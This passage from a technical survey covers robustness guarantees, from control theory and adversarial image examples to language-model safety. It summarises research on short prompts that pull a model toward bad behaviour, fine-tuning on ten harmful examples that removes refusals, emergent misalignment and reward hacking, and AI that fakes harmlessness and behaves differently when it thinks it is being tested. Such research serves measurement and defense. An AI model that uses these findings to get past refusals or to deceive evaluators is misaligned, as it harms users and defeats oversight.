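Young also reports a theorem by Georgiou and Smith that uses the gap to guarantee stability. If a controller stabilises a plant, its stability margin is 1 divided by the largest factor by which the loop amplifies disturbances. The controller stabilises every plant within distance β of the original exactly when this margin is greater than β. The theorem also holds for the ν-gap. For unit feedback around P₁, the margin is 1/√2, or about 0.71. P₃ is only 0.02 from P₁, so the same feedback is guaranteed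 to stabilise it. The theorem gives no guarantee for P₂, whose distance of 0.888 is above the margin.

A controller that stabilises a plant always has a positive margin under the gap metric, so its stability is never brittle. The engineer still has to find out how far the real plant is from the model. Recordings of the plant without feedback may not be enough, since a little noise would hide the difference between P₁ and P₂.

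### Low-stakes decisions

Retraining can keep a learned system's errors from adding up, provided that no single error does too much damage first. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the average over long periods matters. The formal version uses three quantities:

- U_t(y) is the expected utility if the AI gives output y at step t and behaves as an aligned system from then on.
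- ρ is the largest possible difference in U_t between two outputs.
- k is the delay in retraining, measured in decisions. Data from one decision can influence the system k decisions later.

The goal is for total utility over T decisions to be within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve, where the O allows for a constant factor. Like u in imitation learning, ρ measures the loss from a single bad decision when good ones follow.

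Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision approaches zero as T grows. If the constant factor is 1, ρ is $1 and k is 100, the bound is $100,000 for a million decisions, or 10 cents each. For 100 million decisions, it is $1 million, or 1 cent each. The system may behave badly whenever circumstances change, but it then adapts, and the cost of adapting is small when averaged over many decisions.

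Christiano's argument that training can achieve this goal assumes that the training objective measures U_t correctly, although many decisions have effects that show up only years later. It also assumes that neural networks behave roughly as the √T bound predicts. That bound is a theorem about convex losses, roughly those with a single valley, and neural networks' losses are not convex, but Christiano expects similar behaviour based on experiments so far. Finally, the argument assumes that the AI cannot corrupt its training or seize resources before retraining corrects it. Christiano proposes the low-stakes setting as a way to work on finding a good objective, which is one part of alignment, separately from the problem of catastrophes. Even in this setting, a great deal can go wrong through thousands of small changes that people do not understand.

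The bound is useless if one decision can be catastrophic. If ρ is a billion dollars instead of one dollar, the bound for 100 million decisions is 10^15 dollars. Retraining also cannot repair a tank that has already burst. In high-stakes settings, the system has to be right the first time, so developers need to know the probability of a catastrophe before one has happened.

### Estimating the probability of a catastrophe

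*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the non-profit Alignment Research Center, addresses this problem using the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action leading to large-scale harm. A second program, the catastrophe detector, judges each suggestion. The task is to estimate how likely the detector is to flag a suggestion when the assistant's inputs come from a given distribution.

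If that probability is low enough, billions of samples may contain no failure, and a deliberate search may not find one either. The researchers therefore try to calculate the probability from the network's internal structure. They treat the assistant and the detector as one large network, start with a description of the input distribution, and approximate how each layer in turn transforms it, up to the final yes-or-no output.

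The simplest version describes the activations at each layer by a normal distribution with the correct means, variances and covariances. This can miss the events that matter. Suppose an activation is 1,000 with probability one in a million and zero otherwise, so its mean is 0.001 and its variance is about 1. Under a normal distribution with that mean and variance, the probability of exceeding 500 is practically zero, but the true probability is one in a million.

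Another version describes the activations as sums of independent features. If a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, and each is active 1 per cent of the time, the estimate is 0.01^20, or 10^(−40). Sampling could not produce such a low figure. But the estimate holds only if the features are independent. If all 20 always occur together, the true probability is 1 per cent. The method may also fail to learn the relevant features, because it selects those that best describe typical behaviour.

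In the experiments that the Alignment Research Center describes, these methods had not beaten importance sampling, an older technique that draws suspicious inputs more often and corrects for this in the calculation. The researchers also say they do not yet know how to build a suitable catastrophe detector.

They argue that even rough estimates of the probability of catastrophic behaviour could be valuable. An AI that only pretends to be harmless may behave well in almost every test, but it will occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested. Its probability of catastrophic behaviour would therefore be far higher than that of a harmless system, which is very unlikely to take a complicated catastrophic action by accident. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand could still be enough to tell the two apart.

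### Rare failures at scale

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough for widely used AI systems, for three reasons. Even a tiny failure rate leads to many failures over millions of uses. A single failure can spread, for example if an AI system copies itself. Competition may favour systems that perform better at the expense of alignment, so failures may become more common over time.

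Großmann accepts that many applications do not need perfect behaviour, but argues that approximate alignment may still not be enough in practice, because rare failures can accumulate, spread and grow under competitive pressure.

Repeated use is the weakest of these reasons on its own, because the benefits accumulate too. Suppose each use of a system is worth 1 dollar, and one use in a million causes 1,000 dollars of damage. A million uses then bring a million dollars in benefits and 1,000 dollars in expected damage, and the ratio is the same at any scale. Repetition becomes decisive when a single failure can destroy more than all the uses are worth, because a million uses carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure.

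The case is stronger when failures spread, because a small failure can then become a large one. If each failure causes 0.9 further failures on average, one initial failure leads to an average of 10 in total, including itself. If each causes more than one on average, the expected total grows without limit until something stops the spread. A lower rate of initial failures delays such an outbreak but does not make it smaller.

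The third reason matters less the faster people find and correct failures. A failure rate of one in a million that doubles every month reaches one in a thousand after 10 months and near certainty after 20. But if corrections reduce the rate quickly enough, the total risk stays small even over unlimited time. For example, if the chance of failure in month t is at most p/t², the chance of ever failing is below 1.65p.

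## Few errors against an adversary who looks for them

A failure rate measures how often a system fails on inputs that arrive by chance, but someone who wants the system to fail will choose the input. If a spam filter lets through one spam message in a million, a spammer who finds such a message can send it to everyone. The spammer cares less about how many errors the filter makes than about how small a change will get a given message through.

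Researchers have studied this most closely in image classifiers. A change too small for people to see can make a classifier give a wrong answer, and researchers call the changed image an adversarial example.

### Error share and nearest error

Let E be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The error share is the probability that a random input is in E, and d(x, E) is the distance from an input x to the nearest error. For images, this is often the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

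A classifier's error rate and the average distance from an input to the nearest error do not determine each other. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, and a classifier errs on 1 per cent of them. If the errors are all below 0.01, the average input is about 0.5 from an error. If they form 1,000 tiny, evenly spaced intervals, every input is within 0.0005 of an error.

An image has far more dimensions, and in that many dimensions even errors that all lie on one side can be close to almost every point. Suppose a classifier has a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, and we add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image. If the classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, the boundary is at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original image, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ =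 0.1 and an error share of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance 0.23.

That distance is the same in any number of dimensions, because only noise in the direction of the boundary matters. The length of the noise, however, is about σ√n for n pixel values. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) compare the two lengths in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. The noise has length 0.17 with three values and 5.54 with the 3,072 values of a small colour image. For the image, the nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

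Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula fits them. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in 10 classes, and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network got 1 per cent of noisy copies wrong, then searched for the nearest error with an attack algorithm. Most of the distances were close to the formula's prediction. In one case, a network labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. A search for an error with any wrong label found one at 0.024. The nearest errors may be even closer, since an attack can miss them.

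### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

One might hope that a cleverly shaped error set could stay further away. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits this hope for noisy images. If a classifier errs on a share μ of them, the share within distance r of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ)

This holds for every classifier, and a flat boundary is the best case. If μ is 1 per cent, at least half of the noisy images are within 2.33σ of an error, and at least 99 per cent are within 4.65σ. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise itself has length about 388σ.

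Making errors rarer helps surprisingly little. When one noisy image in a million is misclassified, at least half of the noisy images are within 4.75σ of an error, and at one in a billion that distance rises only to 6σ.

The inequality does not cover the clean image at the centre of the noise. Suppose a classifier errs only on images more than 389.6σ from the clean one. About 1 per cent of noisy copies are that far away, and because the length of the noise varies so little, half of the copies are within about 1.6σ of an error. The evidence that clean images also have errors nearby comes from experiments such as the one with the panda.

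For the five models that Ford and colleagues measured, the distances from noisy images to errors were already close to the theoretical maximum for their error rates in noise. Moving the errors much further away would therefore require fewer errors in noise, which is also difficult to achieve. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9 per cent of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5 per cent of new ones.

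### Are nearby errors inevitable?

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended earlier results for spheres, normal distributions and strings of bits to a much wider class of input spaces. The argument uses concentration of measure, a property of some spaces in which almost every point is close to any set that contains at least half of the probability. If a classifier errs on a fixed share of such a space, such as 1 per cent, concentration implies that at least half of the space is close to an error. Applying concentration again to that half shows that nearly all of the space is close to an error.

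Suppose, for example, that each input has 10,000 independent entries, distance is the number of entries changed, and the error share is 1 per cent. By McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, an adversary can turn at least 99 per cent of inputs into errors by changing at most 304 entries in each, or about 3 per cent. With a million entries, changing 0.3 per cent is enough. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) showed that attackers can also find such errors in polynomial time if the initial error probability is not negligible.

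But the pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images are concentrated. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from samples of image datasets and concluded that it was not the only reason for the weakness of existing classifiers, so better ones might exist.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) later proved that a robust classifier is possible only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a set of very small volume. Photographs may well meet this condition, since randomly chosen pixel values almost never look like a photograph. The condition is not sufficient, because two classes could occupy small sets right next to each other. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that a sufficient condition also requires the classes to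 be well separated. When the data occupy such small sets, the impossibility theorems no longer apply, and theory alone does not settle whether adversarial examples are inevitable.

### Proving a certified radius

If an input has a certified radius R, changing it by less than R provably does not change the classifier's answer. An attack gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, and a certificate gives a lower limit.

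Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, the range of values that a network can produce when its input varies within a given region. Suppose a network keeps its answer as long as the score

y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

is positive, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. We want to prove this for every x between −1 and 1.

- **Intervals:** Each ReLU term is between 0 and 1, so y is at least −0.5. This proves nothing, because it ignores the fact that the two terms cannot both be 1.
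- **Linear bounds:** In this range, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Their sum is at most 1, so y is at least 0.5, which completes the proof.
- **Branch and bound:** If we treat positive and negative x separately, one term is zero in each case, and even simple intervals show that y is at least 0.5.

In larger networks, linear bounds are often too loose, so verifiers combine them with branching. Each ReLU unit whose input could have either sign may double the number of cases. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all such networks.

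A Lipschitz constant gives a much cheaper certificate. Suppose a change of length t to the input changes the list of class scores by at most Lt. The gap between any two scores then changes by at most √2 Lt, so if the top score leads by M, the certified radius is

R = M/(√2 L)

Computing this takes only one run of the classifier, but L is hard to keep small. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on L, but with 20 layers that each have a constant of 2, that bound is about a million. A lead of 10 then gives a radius of only 0.000007. Researchers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of at most 1 and train them to produce large leads.

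A large lead alone does not make a network robust. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes a new classifier out of an existing one. It adds normal noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the new classifier's answer stays the same for every change shorter than

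R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up.

In the proof, an adversary moves the input by a distance t. All the noisy copies move with it, but the old and new clouds of copies overlap. The worst original classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even with that classifier, the top answer keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ), and the runner-up's probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + t/σ). These bounds are equal when t = R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about the original classifier.

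For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the calculation is

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

This is also 2.33σ, the distance in the isoperimetric inequality. If the top answer is correct, at least half of the noisy copies are within 1.16 of an input that the original classifier gets wrong, yet no change shorter than 1.16 alters the smoothed answer. To change the vote, an adversary would have to push about half of the copies into errors with a single move, and different copies may need different moves. Random queries turn a small share of errors into a guarantee for a particular input, as they do when correcting nearly linear functions.

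Estimating the probabilities takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the largest radius the method can certify at σ = 0.5 is about 1.9. With 1,000 copies, it is about 1.2. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images this way at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and trains a second network to predict the vote instead.

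Answering without a certificate takes far fewer copies, but the procedure abstains if the vote is too close. An adversary can exploit this by moving the input a distance of almost R, where the vote may be nearly tied.

### What a certificate leaves open

For a correct answer, a certified radius R is a tolerance in the harm curve, because changes shorter than R cause no error. But the guarantee holds only for the kind of distance used in the proof. If every value in a 224 by 224 colour image changes by one brightness level out of 255, the total change has length 1.52, already beyond the radius of 1.16. A certificate that allows every value to change by up to two levels does not cover a change of three levels in a single pixel.

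Distance in pixels also differs from distance in meaning, since fog or a change of contrast can alter nearly every pixel of a picture without changing its meaning. Ford and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 classifier against small adversarial changes made it worse at handling fog and changes of contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, its accuracy was 55 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinarily trained classifier.

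Small changes can also alter what an image means. A change of 80 levels in each of ten pixel values has a length of about 1, and it could be enough to add a faint decimal point to a scanned prescription. A certificate of 1.16 would then guarantee that the classifier gives the same answer for both doses.

Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves an answer is stable, whether or not it is correct. If a classifier confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit, a large radius only means that small changes to the image will not correct the mistake. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the answer is correct and the certificate reaches a given radius. This share may be lower on other inputs. In one of Ford and colleagues' tests, a network's accuracy on noisy ImageNet photographs fell from 57 to 10 per cent when the photographs were also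 compressed.

Finally, the program that issues certificates can be wrong. The theorems assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. A common method for estimating Lipschitz constants also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a faulty certifier approved 98.42 per cent of a test set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that distance.

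### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is a compromise between average accuracy and protection against every small change. It requires a classifier to answer correctly for all but a small share ρ of small changes to an input, drawn from a stated distribution. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that training for the worst case is too conservative, because it reduces ordinary accuracy and requires much more computing. Allowing a few errors reduces both the loss of accuracy and the amount of computing.

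The case for tolerating rare errors is strong when nobody is choosing the changes to the input. Suppose a flat boundary separates a 224 by 224 colour image from the nearest error, and random noise added to the image is ten times as long as the distance to that boundary. The chance that the noise crosses it is about 10^(−329). Ordinary camera sensor noise will effectively never produce that error, so removing it would not be worth making the classifier less accurate.

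An adversary can exploit the same tolerance. If ρ is 1 per cent, someone who tries random changes needs only about 100 attempts on average to find an error. A guided search can find errors that random attempts would almost never find, as in the panda example. Ford and colleagues conclude that errors on randomly corrupted images are enough to show that a classifier is insecure.

The choice therefore depends on who or what produces the changes, and on whether an attacker can keep trying. Smoothing can combine the two approaches, because the original classifier only has to be right on most noisy copies of an input, and the vote over those copies provides the worst-case guarantee. But each answer requires running the classifier many times, and the guarantee holds only up to the certified radius.

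### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In each task, a tool has a limited time to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets of tasks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

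The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but some of the tasks set for it allowed changes to only a single pixel. The overall success rate of 94 per cent is also a poor guide to everyday use, because the organisers of several task sets had removed the easiest cases or selected hard ones.

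Certified accuracy gives a better idea of what a user can expect. In the table, Ladner and colleagues allow every pixel value to change by up to the stated amount. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which uses networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, instead limits the total length of the change, as do Cohen and colleagues. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Source and method | Images | Change allowed | Correct (%) | Correct and certified (%) |
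|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues, bound propagation | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | 83.5 | 66.0 |
| Ladner and colleagues, bound propagation | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 57.2 | 35.5 |
| Ladner and colleagues, bound propagation | Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 per value | 41.2 | 27.8 |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | length 0.14 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | length 0.42 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
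| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz | ImageNet | length 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz | ImageNet | length 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing (2019) | ImageNet | length 1 | 57 | 37 |

The ImageNet networks of Hu and colleagues have 2 billion parameters, far more than earlier networks of this type. For perturbations up to length 1, they still certify fewer images than smoothing did in 2019, but their certificates are not probabilistic and need only one run of the network. Smoothing can also use large existing models. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) combines a classifier of 87 million parameters with a 552-million-parameter model that first removes the noise.

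Exact verification remains slow. For the six networks in the certified-training benchmark, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided after 1,000 seconds on each. Tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample at least once, and the winner did so once. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to supply proofs that others can check.

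Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are especially difficult to certify. Their standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier. The 2026 competition included a set of tasks for vision transformers, but the networks had at most 76,000 parameters, and each pixel value could change by only one brightness level.

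## Language models that are close to a safe model

Nobody can yet certify a large language model the way researchers certify small image classifiers, but developers can still hope that a model is close to a safe one. "Close" could mean that it gives almost the same outputs, has almost the same weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), or learned from almost the same data. Models that are close in one of these senses can be far apart in another. For example, reordering a network's neurons changes many weights without changing any output.

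### Rare outputs and chosen prompts

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat the probabilities that a model gives to texts as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The model P is a mixture of two components, P₋, which behaves badly, and P₊, which behaves well. Before anyone enters a prompt, P₋ has weight α. The total variation distance between P and P₊ is at most α, so if α is one in a million, P is extremely close to P₊.

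A prompt changes the balance. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component after a prompt s are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

so a prompt that resembles the bad component's writing makes the model more likely to continue in the same way. If prompts came from the model's own distribution, the weight of the bad component would still average α. But a user can choose a prompt that the good component would almost never write, and a small total variation distance puts no limit on how the model continues such a text.

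The framework, which Wolf and colleagues call Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for one kind of behaviour. Their main theorem makes two further assumptions:

- After any prompt, the bad component's average score is at most γ, a negative number.
- The components are β-distinguishable. Each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) by more than β on average.

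For every ε above zero, some prompt then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

In the proof, the prompt consists of sentences drawn from the bad component. The log odds of that component start near −log(1/α) and rise by about β per sentence, so it dominates after roughly log(1/α)/β sentences. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives four sentences if α is one in a million and seven if α is one in a trillion, so an attacker needs only three more sentences when the bad component is a million times rarer.

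If the two components write almost alike, β is close to zero and the prompt becomes impractically long. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, was about five times as large after training with human feedback as before. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. If α fell from one in a thousand to one in a billion while β rose fivefold, log(1/α)/β would drop by 40 per cent, and the model would be easier to mislead.

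The researchers could not extract the true bad component from a model, so they used a second model, trained to behave badly, as a stand-in. They estimated that the chat model would change its behaviour after about three sentences from the stand-in, and it did. The theory also covers two common defences. A fixed safety instruction at the start lengthens the prompt needed to change the model's behaviour, roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. Generating n answers and showing only the best one adds log(n)/β sentences to that prompt, which is 1.4 for a thousand answers if β is 5.

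Many deployed systems do not meet the theorem's assumptions. A prompt filter may block the prompt that the proof constructs. If another filter replaces harmful answers with refusals, the text that reaches the user no longer follows the mixture P. Filters also make mistakes, but the theorem gives no way to find them. The theorem also assumes that the weights stay fixed. If developers retrain the model between attempts or adjust its internal activity as it runs, the attacker no longer faces a single P. Finally, the theorem requires the bad component to stay bad after every prompt, and a real model may not have such a component.

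### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Even without an attacker, rare failures add up over many uses. OpenAI estimates how often a model misbehaves by simulating its deployment, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this method loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

A model that rarely gives harmful answers when asked each question once can still give them when asked many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five,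 the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate such probabilities with fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity so that harmful answers became common, then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The estimates varied greatly with wording, so a low estimate for one request is a poor guide to another request with the same meaning. For one request, the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 0.19.

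Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the risk of the riskiest request among many future ones. For each test request, they estimate the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They take the ten highest values of p and plot −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of requests. The points often lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to make the forecast.

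In effect, the exponent of the probability shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in requests. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has probability 10^(−6), and the riskiest in 1,000 has probability 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for the riskiest in 10,000 is 10^(−2.67), or about 0.002, and for the riskiest in 100,000 it is about 0.017.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The test requests came from the same distribution as the later ones, but a developer cannot count on the two matching.

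Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain when the method fails in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion uses will include about a hundred. If these prompts are of a different kind from the rest, the line through the test results gives no information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on real users' prompts marked as toxic, and the forecast was too low for all eleven.

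One remedy is to train the model so that its riskiest test results predict its worst results in use. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk did.

The lack of certain kinds of test has already mattered in practice. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said it had not seen signs of such severe misalignment in its pre-release audits. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

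A low rate of bad outputs in a test gives an average-case guarantee for users who resemble those in the test, but not for new kinds of request or for people who choose their prompts to cause harm.

### Safety basins

Closeness in weights matters because developers round weights to save memory and users train open models further. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions. They scaled each direction to the size of the weights in each layer, then moved the weights by up to half that size either way. At each step, they sent the model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse.

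The models kept refusing harmful requests while their weights stayed near the original values, a region Peng and colleagues call a "safety basin". Beyond a certain distance, the refusals disappeared almost at once, although the models still wrote fluently. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics declined gradually, so a developer who watches only those scores would see no sudden change when the refusals disappear.

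So for random changes, the harm curve is flat up to a tolerance and then jumps. Fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) can quickly move a model out of the basin. After Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ten harmful examples, the share of 520 harmful requests that it failed to refuse rose from 0.2 to 85.2 per cent. When they instead fine-tuned it on a mix of 100 harmful and 100 safe examples, it stayed in the basin and remained safe.

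The difference has the same geometric cause as the errors near noisy images. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random change of length r typically moves the model only about r/84,000 along any given direction, so it almost never reaches an edge of the basin that is close in only a few directions. Training on harmful examples, however, moves the weights in whatever direction makes harmful answers more likely.

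A safety guarantee can cover weight changes in every direction, but the changes it covers are very small. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9 when normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.003 is added to every weight. The paper derives a lower bound on safety from how far fine-tuning moves the weights.

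The argument behind randomised smoothing shows that, if the noise stays in place, the average score remains at least 0.5 for every change shorter than 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.004. The noise has a length of about 250. A single training step that changes each weight by 0.00001 has a length of about 0.8, which is about 200 times too long for the guarantee to apply.

Later work has tried to keep fine-tuned models inside the basin. *AsFT* (2025) restricts fine-tuning to a narrow basin. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) summarises earlier findings that simply freezing the weights that seem most important for safety does not work. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead repairs the model after fine-tuning. It reports a wider and deeper basin than competing methods achieve, but it too measures the basin in random directions.

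Such measurements predict the effect of fine-tuning only roughly. Llama 2 scored 85 on Peng and colleagues' measure of basin size, and Vicuna, another open model, scored 73. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples each, Llama 2 failed to refuse 85 per cent of the requests and Vicuna failed to refuse 89 per cent.

A wide basin is good evidence that small accidental changes to the weights will leave refusals in place. It offers little protection against someone who trains the model to stop refusing. It is also weak evidence that the model will avoid harms that refusals do not prevent, such as bad advice in answer to an innocent question.

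### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not warn the user about them. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the trained model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised dictators and recommended crimes. It gave misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6 per cent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

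In the control experiment, the training data contained the same flawed code, but users requested it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The two datasets differ in only a few words, yet the resulting models behaved very differently.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields stayed aligned. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot when checking training data by eye, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when it rewarded wrong answers.

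The bad lessons don't have to be deliberate, either. Anthropic reported broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed this up at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

The most extensive comparison so far is *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items, leaving out items from the subject of the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no effect. They found that two models with the same overall rate of misbehavior can misbehave in different ways, such as deceiving users or insulting them, so the overall rate is a poor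 measure of harm.

The rates also depend on the questions, the model that grades the answers, and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. When Nadaf repeated the original comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, training on the flawed code led to misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of samples, and training on the security-course version did so in 4.5 to 8 per cent, so the expected difference did not appear.

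Recovery from misalignment is similarly uncertain. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the misalignment in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw an even faster recovery in a smaller model after training on good financial advice. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and most of the apparent recovery disappeared when the lengths were matched.

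### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about who is speaking. Someone who gives bad medical advice without a warning is probably careless or malicious in other ways, so learning to imitate that person affects the model's answers on every subject. The rival explanation is that the weight changes that help with the narrow task may also happen to affect unrelated behaviour, without the model imitating any particular kind of person.

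Experiments on models' internal activity give the first explanation some support. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that is strongest in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models and linked them to stories about villains and domination in web text.

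Nadaf identified such patterns before any fine-tuning and then suppressed them throughout training on bad examples. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while suppressing random patterns made no difference. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in the examples, so the suppression may have blocked that learning as well as its generalisation. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open, because each explanation rests on different models and data.

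### Diluting the bad examples

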